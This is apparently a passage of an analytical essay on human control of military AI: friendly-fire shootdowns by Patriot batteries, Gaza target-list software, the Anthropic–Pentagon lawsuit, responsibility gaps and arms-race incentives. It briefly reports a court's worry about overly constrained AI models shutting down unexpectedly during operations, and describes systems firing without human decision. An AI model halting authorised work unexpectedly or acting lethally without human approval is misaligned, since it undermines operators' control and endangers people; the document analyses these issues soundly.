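During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed the missile was heading towards them, so they fired. A British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

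On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had identified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 directive, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready and killed the pilot, though nobody had decided to shoot.

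John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, calculated that the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the American Patriot batteries' 11 engagements. The other nine were successful attacks on missiles. Even a system that mostly worked could have such a high rate, because there were thousands of friendly aircraft in the sky and few enemy missiles. A Pentagon advisory board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The operators were there to catch such errors, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than check it.

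In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending and had transmitted a military code. Writers often discuss the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns. Singer, for instance, has cited it as an example of a crew trusting a computer over the evidence, but the investigation supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

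The investigators thought an operator had probably picked up the military code from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. The equipment was partly at fault, because the large screens in front of him did not show altitude and someone had to read it from a smaller display. But the altitude on that display was correct, and the crew would have let the airliner pass if they had relied on the computer's data.

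Training operators to distrust computers might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner. The operators in both cases lacked time and an independent check, such as another radar crew or a working radio link to someone with a wider view.

### Target lists in Gaza

Since 2023, the dispute over human control has been more about software that proposes people and buildings to bomb than about missile defence. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that intelligence officers had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israel used such systems on a much larger scale.

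The most detailed account comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They described a program called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants. The officers said that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters. A second program alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

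The officers said that early in the war the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program was right about 90 per cent of the time. It then approved the list for general use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would show that the program had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a policeman, a rescue worker, or someone who had inherited a fighter's telephone, all of which the officers named as typical errors.

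If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not fighters. The figure describes people the software had already flagged, so unlike a laboratory error rate, it already takes into account that civilians greatly outnumber fighters. But the army checked the sample against its own intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes. The officers also said the list grew or shrank depending on how high commanders set the threshold.

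At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, the work would take one person about six years, but a large staff could have done it within weeks. The short reviews therefore reflected choices about how many analysts to assign and how many targets to attack as much as any limit of the technology.

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said the system's output was not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own orders.

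The officers and the military agree that software gathered information about individuals and that a person approved the attacks. They disagree about whether officers treated the software's output as a list of targets and how carefully anyone checked it. The officers spoke anonymously and may have seen only part of the process. The military describes what its rules require, but officers could have ignored those rules. Time-stamped records of each decision could settle the dispute, but the military has not published any.

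Some of the officers preferred the machine. One told Abraham that he and his colleagues had lost people on 7 October, whereas the program worked coldly. His reasoning is close to Arkin's argument that robots do not take revenge. But the program did not restrain the officers as Arkin's ethical governor would have. According to the same interviews, commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, and the software let them apply that limit to thousands of men.

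### The wars of 2025 and 2026

There are more examples from later wars, but they have been reported in less detail. The Associated Press reported that Israeli officers used AI to sort through intelligence on possible targets before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The United States used AI similarly in its war with Iran the next year. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions. The Israeli military could say the same of Gaza, so the assurance means little without knowing how long people spent on each target and how many they rejected.

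The war in Ukraine provides examples at both ends of the range. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and software could take over if the radio signal failed. Four months earlier, Russia had deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The V2U is much closer to the weapon campaigners have warned about since 2012, but lists like the one in Gaza may have affected far more people.

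### Between the robot and the soldier

The early assessments mostly compared two cases: a robot that finds and kills a person without human approval, and a soldier who looks at the target and decides, perhaps with better sensors than before. Neither case describes an officer who approves names from a list.

The weapon is often an ordinary guided bomb dropped by a pilot, so it does not meet the UN negotiators' definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires the weapon to identify, select and engage targets by itself. But the software has already done much of the selecting by narrowing more than two million people in Gaza to the ones an officer would review. The officer could remove a name but did not decide from scratch who was a fighter, and never saw the thousands of similar people whom the program had rated just below the threshold.

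The tracing condition is hard to meet here because knowledge is split among several people. The programmers know which data the software uses but nothing about the man on the list. The officer knows his name but may not know why the program selected him, and the pilot knows only the coordinates. The commander who set the threshold may never have heard of him. Each of them acted deliberately, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake.

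Kozyulin came close to predicting this in 2018, when he feared that people would be left with one button for approving a machine's decisions. He expected speed to be the cause, but an analyst has hours to check the evidence on a man asleep in his house. In Gaza, the pressure came from the number of names.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the question of human control led to a lawsuit between the US government and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 the Defense Department had begun using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

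On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model does not do what people intend.

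Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital. But he objected that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that choose and attack targets with no human in the loop, and that the guardrails for using them did not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

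Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance. Common Dreams quotes him demanding that Anthropic allow use "for all lawful purposes" and saying that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never thought operational decisions were its business and that its concerns were limited to exceptions for these two uses.

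If both descriptions are accurate, the two sides disagreed about who should decide later and had no immediate dispute over any particular weapon. American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own policy, Directive 3000.09, so a promise to stay within the law would not have guaranteed what Anthropic asked for. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) adds that "any lawful use" depends on how the administration interprets its duties under humanitarian law. The government's concern was also real, because an army that builds a supplier's model into its operations does not want the supplier's rules to stop it during a war.

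In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department cancelled its contracts. He had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

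On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

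Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic's exception would not have applied to a system like the one in Gaza that the officers described, as long as a person approved each name. The uses Amodei listed as acceptable include intelligence analysis and operational planning, which produce such target lists.

### Speed and lives

Commanders object to approving each attack because the delay can get their own soldiers killed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 50 seconds after it appears 15 kilometres away. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand the screen and approve a shot, the ship has lost two-fifths of its time to defend itself. On land, a gun that survives because an approval came late may keep shelling a town. An army that insists on approval for every drone also needs an operator for each one, which its enemy may not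 need.

Hegseth's strategy extends this argument from single shots to whole campaigns. It states that "speed wins" and orders the development of AI agents for everything from planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set deadlines for working out the details.

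One reply is that deciding faster can also mean making mistakes faster. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado would probably have saved two allied airmen by waiting a little longer, but they could not have known that, and they would have died if the aircraft had been the missile they took it for. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement and opens with a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. As the title suggests, soldiers under that kind of strain make fatal errors too, so the case for human judgement cannot rest on people being accurate.

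The argument from speed is also much stronger for some targets than for others. It is close to decisive for incoming missiles, which have nobody aboard and let a captain judge the surroundings in advance. It is fairly strong for a jammed drone diving at a tank. It hardly applies to a suspected fighter at home with his family, because he will usually still be there if an analyst takes 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds. An army might answer that it has thousands of such targets and that a slower campaign would get more of its soldiers killed. But it could hire more analysts or attack fewer houses, and requiring it to record the time spent on each decision would at least reveal which choice it had made.

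## Who is responsible for an unlawful killing by a machine

A court can try a soldier who shoots prisoners. But if an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, there seems little point in putting the weapon on trial, and the people who built and launched it may not have wanted or expected the attack. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes a wrong but no person can fairly be held responsible. Some critics consider the gap a sufficient reason not to use autonomous weapons. Others deny that it exists, or would address it through compensation instead of punishment.

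### Machines that learn

The idea comes from a paper about civilian machines, *The responsibility gap*, in which Matthias (2004) argued that people are responsible only for what they can control. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is responsible. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the result, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine then does something the manual doesn't describe. For example, the person who lights a candle is responsible if it sets fire to a house, but the maker is responsible if it explodes.

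Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how difficult it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision depended on what the rover had learned on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so an error does not prove that anyone built it badly. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

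An army can avoid part of this problem by freezing a weapon's software before deployment, so that the weapon is deployed with the same program the army tested. But the army still cannot read a neural network's rules as it could read a list of instructions. It can only test the network on examples and observe the outputs.

### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons three years later, apparently without knowing of Matthias's paper, which his notes do not cite. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow argues as follows:

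1. An army can fight justly only if others can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer is not responsible, unless he or she was negligent, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that its designers neither predicted nor controlled.
4. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence what the weapon attacks but do not determine it.
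5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow starts from respect, arguing that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to a weapon for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person.

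A programmer can escape responsibility if the weapon's makers warned buyers that it sometimes attacks the wrong target, because the buyers then took on that risk. The makers also become less responsible as the weapon learns from its own experience, much as parents become less responsible for their children once the children have left home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to punish an officer for the machine's choice.

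An army could destroy a machine that killed unlawfully, but Sparrow argues that this would be a punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that might move people to sympathy. An army would have no moral reason to send such a machine into battle instead of a soldier. Lin and colleagues compare destroying a dangerous robot to putting down a dangerous animal, which prevents further harm but does not punish anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is unusual in taking seriously the idea that the robots themselves might be responsible.

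Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control everything they do but are too immature to bear full responsibility. The comparison depends on a strong sense of autonomy, in which a machine acts on something like its own beliefs and values. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has not made that kind of choice, and Sparrow concedes that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem. Matthias's narrower worry about unpredictable machines fits today's drones better than Sparrow's example of an aircraft that decides to kill prisoners.

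But Sparrow also noticed that a version of the problem arises when a person approves an attack while relying on an AI's description of the target. This version fits the officers in Gaza who approved names from a list better than it fits most weapons that now attack by themselves.

### The bombing at Tarnak Farms

On 17 April 2002, Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw flashes on the ground in Afghanistan, believed he was under fire and dropped a 500-pound bomb. The flashes came from Canadian soldiers on a night exercise. The bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. Singer reports the case along with a Navy officer's question about who would have been accountable if an autonomous aircraft had dropped the bomb. The officer wondered whether it would be the programmers, the squadron's commander, the senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or all of them together.

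Even with a human pilot, the punishment was modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004) reports that Schmidt's flight leader had warned him to make sure the people below were not friendly, and a controller had told him to "stand by" and then to "hold fire". The general who decided the case found him guilty of dereliction of duty and called his claim of self-defence a pretext. But this was a disciplinary procedure, not a court-martial, which Schmidt had first demanded and then asked to avoid. He received a written reprimand, lost $5,672 in pay (the most the procedure allowed), and could no longer fly Air Force aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *General Carlson’s Decisions in Tarnak Farms Cases* records that the other pilot, Major William Umbach, received a reprimand for his leadership.

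The case against Schmidt rested largely on an order he had disobeyed. Suppose the aircraft had instead been a drone programmed to attack anything that appeared to shoot at it. If it had bombed the Canadians despite receiving the order to hold fire, investigators would look for a defect. If nobody had sent the order because nobody was watching, they would have to ask who had decided to let it fly unwatched.

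### What a prosecutor or claimant would have to prove

A mistaken attack on allies is normally a matter for military discipline, not a war crime. To see how the law of war would apply, suppose the drone instead bombs a village wedding where guests are firing rifles into the air. In one version, the failure is foreseeable because tests had shown that the software often mistakes celebratory gunfire for an attack. In the other, the failure is unforeseeable because the drone had passed thorough tests, including tests with celebratory gunfire, but misidentified the gunfire at the wedding due to a rare combination of lights and heat that no reasonable tester would have thought to try.

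*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that a war crime requires a person to act "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter and generally requires both intent and knowledge. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) distinguishes causing a death from being legally responsible for it. A programmer's error may help to cause the deaths at the wedding, but a court could convict the programmer only if he or she intended the deaths, knew they would occur or recklessly risked them. That is especially hard to show when the weapon has learned something unexpected or misread its sensors.

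Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. A prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. This doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to a robot, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime, which a machine without intentions cannot do, and because a commander cannot punish a machine. The doctrine is easier to apply if a general does nothing after learning that a captain keeps launching a drone with a deadly fault.

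The families could instead sue the manufacturer for compensation. Lin and colleagues explain that a manufacturer is negligent if it knew of a danger and gave no warning, or if it failed to take proper care against a danger it should have foreseen. A court can divide the blame, for example by giving 90 per cent to one company for bad recognition software and 10 per cent to another for a poor camera. A manufacturer usually defends itself by showing that it followed its industry's standards, but a new industry may have almost none.

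American arms makers have further protection. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a supplier is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Families of people killed when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system, but a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

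A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a claimant has to show that the attack broke international law but not that any particular person was guilty. Victims usually depend on their own government to bring the claim, and an international court can hear the claim only if both states have accepted the court's authority.

| Who | What someone would have to prove | Foreseeable failure | Unforeseeable failure |
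|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Intent or recklessness | Possible, if the programmer hid or ignored the test results | No crime |
| Maker | A defect, a missing warning or a lack of proper care | A good claim if the maker gave no warning, but military immunities may block it | A weak claim |
| Procurement officer | Recklessness for a crime, neglect of duty for discipline | Discipline is more likely than conviction | Neither, if the officer's review was thorough |
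| Commander | Recklessness in launching the drone, or failure to stop subordinates' crimes | Possible, if the commander knew the test results | No crime |
| State | An attack by its forces that broke the law of war | Probably responsible | Doubtful, because a reasonable mistake may break no rule |

Even a foreseeable failure may not lead to a conviction, because everyone involved might have been careless but not reckless. The programmer may have reported the fault, the maker may have mentioned it deep in a manual, the procurement officer may have expected commanders to keep the drone away from villages, and the commander may have trusted the procurement officer's review. Singer would prosecute a programmer whose mistake destroys a village, and a commander who sends a robot where a reasonable person could guess that harm would follow. But Crootof thinks people should be criminally liable only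 if they acted intentionally or recklessly.

### The officer who chose the weapon

Lin and colleagues answered Sparrow in their Navy study by describing military robots as having a "slave morality", because a robot can choose how to reach a goal but not the goal itself. They therefore considered it a tool, and held that people answer for the tools they choose. The commanding officer is to blame for what the robot does, unless someone deliberately misprogrammed it or the factory made it badly and the officer did not know. In their view, this remains true even if the robot can learn, as long as it can't rewrite the part of its program that contains the laws of war.

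Much of this reply shows only that the robot is not responsible, which Sparrow already believed. He also doubted that the officer has enough control to be responsible. Lin and colleagues wrote that a properly programmed robot could disobey orders only by mistake, but a robot that kills unlawfully would most likely do so by mistake.

Their rule works well for the foreseeable failure at the wedding, because the officer knew the test results and chose a bad weapon for a region where wedding guests fire rifles. If the maker hid a manufacturing fault, the maker takes the blame instead. In the unforeseeable failure, the officer chose a well-tested weapon and neither exception applies, so the officer would take the blame for something nobody could have expected. How unfair this is depends on the penalty. Navies often remove a captain whose ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep. An officer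 who accepted a similar rule in advance would have little reason to complain about losing a command, but could reasonably object to prison.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) tries to show what a commander does control. Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur in any of them without that order. The commander of an autonomous drone therefore does not control whether it bombs a particular group of people, because the same order could lead to a different attack or to none. But the commander does control whether anyone faces the risk of a wrongful attack, because there is no such risk if the drone stays on the ground.

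Suppose that a drone has a 1 per cent chance of making an unlawful attack on each mission. A commander who orders 200 missions can't tell which of them will go wrong, but there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. It would be odd for the commander to say afterwards that the result was beyond his or her control.

Himmelreich's argument covers only commanders who could have chosen not to launch. It also addresses only control, not what a person must know to be responsible. The commander in the foreseeable failure had both control and knowledge, while the commander in the unforeseeable failure controlled whether the drone flew but could not have known about the danger. Himmelreich points out that someone can be responsible without being blameworthy, and may instead have a duty to explain and perhaps to apologise. That would give the families at the wedding some of what Sparrow thought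 they were owed, without punishing anyone unfairly.

### Tolerable error rates

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) rejects the comparison between robots and child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and he and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, as when an adult lets a learner drive alone. Whoever sends out a robot that is only almost competent to choose targets is negligent in the same way.

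Simpson and Müller nevertheless accept that nobody would be to blame for some killings by robots. Every engineered product has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that its makers must achieve. A driver who takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons is to blame if the bridge collapses, as is a builder who put too much sand in the concrete. But nobody is to blame if everyone met the required standard, as in Müller's example of the flood.

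For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product met the standard. If officials allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, they need data on thousands of patients to tell whether the drug is acceptable. A weapon might similarly be allowed to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Governments would set the limit, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the deaths that followed. If they all fulfilled their duties, nobody would be to blame, though someone might still owe compensation.

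The civilians who bear this risk have not agreed to it, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The robots must expose enemy civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. A fall in total deaths is not enough. To explain why, they consider a population of 20 million in which each person has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare ways of reducing the danger.

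| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Save most people at the expense of some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Make everyone safer, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The second policy prevents 29 deaths by making the risk to a million people five times as high. The third makes everyone safer, so those who gain less have a weaker complaint. An army that replaces its soldiers with robots removes the danger to the soldiers. Simpson and Müller allow this only if the danger to civilians on the other side falls too.

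Surprisingly, Simpson and Müller's theory implies that nobody may be to blame for the foreseeable failure, in which testers had predicted the deaths, if attacks on weddings are rare enough to stay within the limit. The second condition rules this out if the army could easily have avoided the deaths, for instance by keeping the drone away from villages. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for the unforeseeable failure.

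Like the Navy study's test, the theory requires an army to know how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians. Without that figure, a government could claim that its drones' error rate was within tolerance, and outsiders would have little evidence to contradict it.

### Making the state pay

Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon will eventually cause a disaster nobody intended, such as an armed vessel mistaking a cruise ship for a warship. The factories and railways of the Industrial Revolution also injured many people unintentionally, and courts responded by developing modern tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation without proving a crime. Crootof proposes "war torts" to do the same in international law. A state that used autonomous weapons would have to pay for the serious violations they caused. She argues for strict liability, so a claimant would not have to prove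 fault.

In the 2016 version of the proposal, an attack was a war tort only if it seriously violated the law of war. That would cover many foreseeable failures, but a state might argue that an unforeseeable failure did not violate the law. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) addresses this by also proposing compensation for lawful but unintended harm. The families at the wedding would then have a claim whether or not the failure was foreseeable, and would not have to find out why the software failed.

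A partial precedent is the $61.8 million that the United States agreed in 1996 to pay to the families of the Iranians who died when the Vincennes shot down the airliner. The United States admitted no legal liability, and it settled eight years after the attack, only after Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. Most victims of war do not have a government that will pursue their claims for that long. States have also resisted liability for environmental damage. Crootof cites research finding that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on the subject, but few have come into force. The states with the most autonomous weapons would have the most to lose from a treaty on war torts.

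Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that someone must be personally accountable. Punishment deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and helps them avoid blaming a whole nation. The law of war also requires individuals to answer for war crimes. The report concludes that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the people involved in using fully autonomous weapons.

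Relying on compensation is open to a serious objection when someone was reckless, because a government could pay the families and protect the officer. The objection is much weaker when nobody did anything wrong, since punishing a careful officer would not teach others to be careful, and the families would not see a guilty party condemned. Having to pay might also make a defence ministry test its weapons better, although a rich one could treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war.

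Wars fought by people do not guarantee accountability either. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital. To show that autonomous weapons reduce accountability, a critic has to compare them with the response to Kunduz, not with a system in which every unlawful killing leads to a trial.

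### Whom people blame

The philosopher John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished for a robot's act but no one is culpable. Experiments suggest that the public would still blame somebody. James Igoe Walsh's *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reports a survey experiment in which people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused a bad outcome, and also blamed its designers and programmers. Zwald and colleagues found that people blame a drone's operator less as the drone does more by itself. The two findings are compatible, since blame may move from the operator to leaders, designers or programmers.

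Some people also blame the machine. *AI in the Sky* (2019), by the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues, describes three surveys in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound, which would endanger a child. About 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51 per cent about the drone. Those participants expected the same decision from the human and the machines but blamed them differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command.

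If the public blames the machine for an unlawful killing, the people who deployed it may escape punishment. The public may instead blame the person nearest to the killing, such as an operator who had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash, because blaming the operator protects the institution that designed the job. In both cases, a responsible person would go unpunished even though the public had blamed someone or something.

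### No guilt, no proof or no prosecution

An unlawful killing by a machine can go unpunished because nobody is guilty, because nobody can prove who is, or because the authorities decide not to prosecute. These cases need different remedies, though writers often call all of them a responsibility gap.

| Why nobody is punished | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is guilty | A well-tested drone fails in a way that no one could have expected | Compensation, and limits on where the drone may fly |
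| Nobody can prove guilt | Someone ignored a warning, but no record shows who | Records of decisions, and saved copies of the software |
| Nobody prosecutes | Investigators know what happened, but a superior prefers a reprimand | Prosecutors outside the chain of command |

Missing evidence, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya, may be a more common obstacle to holding someone responsible than the absence of a guilty person. Philosophers have concentrated on the second problem. Large programs can contain millions of lines of code that no single programmer fully knows, and an update may replace the version that was running at the time of the killing. Singer wanted records that trace authority from the designer to the commander in the field. He thought deciding in advance who is responsible for getting things right would also deter carelessness.

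Better records do not help if the authorities will not act on them. In the Tarnak Farms case, the Air Force knew who had dropped the bomb and which order he had disobeyed. It charged both pilots with involuntary manslaughter but later dropped the charges. In August 2021, an American drone that people controlled throughout the strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one.

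In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the most pressing danger is that commanders will use machines as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgement. The pressure to decide faster than a capable enemy makes this more tempting. If Filler is right, armies create part of the gap in responsibility themselves, and could close that part by naming an officer to answer for each mission before it begins. That officer could not then claim that the weapon was someone else's concern, though they would not be guilty of a failure that was unforeseeable.

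It is unclear whether anyone has been prosecuted for a killing by an autonomous weapon. Armies handle many cases through internal discipline and seldom disclose whether a person or the software controlled the weapon when it struck. Legal arguments therefore still rely mostly on hypothetical cases and trials involving other machines.

One of those trials followed the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. Crootof had asked whether anyone could have been held accountable if an autonomous weapon had fired the missile. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder for their part in bringing the launcher to the area and using it. The court found that they had no right as combatants to shoot at any aircraft, so it did not matter whether they had mistaken the airliner for a military one. Prosecutors could not use the same argument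 against soldiers in a regular army, whom the law of war allows to attack military aircraft.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman whom its software had failed to recognise as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. If military prosecutors follow the same pattern, an operator supervising 60 drones who fails to notice that one has chosen a wrong target will be more likely to be punished than the people who decided that one operator could supervise so many.

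## Whether a treaty could prevent arms races, spread and escalation

A government that puts one operator in charge of 60 drones is usually competing with a rival, since an army that needs a pilot for each drone could run out of pilots first. Better targeting software and clearer responsibility would not remove this pressure to compete, because it comes from what each side expects the other to do.

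Altmann and Sauer, who both favour limiting autonomous weapons early, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that governments would build more of these weapons because their rivals did, and that in a crisis each side would have a stronger reason to attack first. They also expected small states and armed groups to acquire the weapons, because parts would be cheap and software easy to copy.

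### A race to remove human approval

Suppose two rivals have equal armies, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a clash. An army whose drones attack without human approval has an 80 per cent chance against one whose drones wait for approval. A government that drops approval loses 10 points because of accidents, and another 25 if it does so alone, because allies and voters object.

| | Rival requires approval | Rival has dropped approval |
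|---|---|---|
| Government requires approval | 50 | 20 |
| Government drops approval | 45 | 40 |

With these invented numbers, a government that is certain its rival requires approval will require it too, since it gets 50 points by doing so and 45 by dropping it. But if it thinks the chance that its rival has dropped approval is more than one in five, it does better to drop approval as well. Both sides can therefore end up with 40 points when both would have preferred 50. Suspicion that the other side has dropped approval is hard to remove, because approval depends on software and orders that a rival cannot see.

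The war in Ukraine has produced an arms race, driven more by jamming than by the delay that human approval causes. Most of the growth so far has been in the number of drones. President Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as the year before, for roughly $2.5 billion, or about $550 each. The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones at first, at about $5,000 each, and eventually 150,000 at about $2,300 each. In a July 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth justified faster buying partly on the grounds that America's adversaries make millions of cheap drones every year.

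Self-guiding drones are a small part of these totals. Ukraine ordered about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to Bondar's study, well under 1 per cent of all the drones it bought. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a $50 million Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, at about $1,500 each. Those kits would equip less than 1 per cent of the drones Ukraine planned to buy, though other companies were selling kits too.

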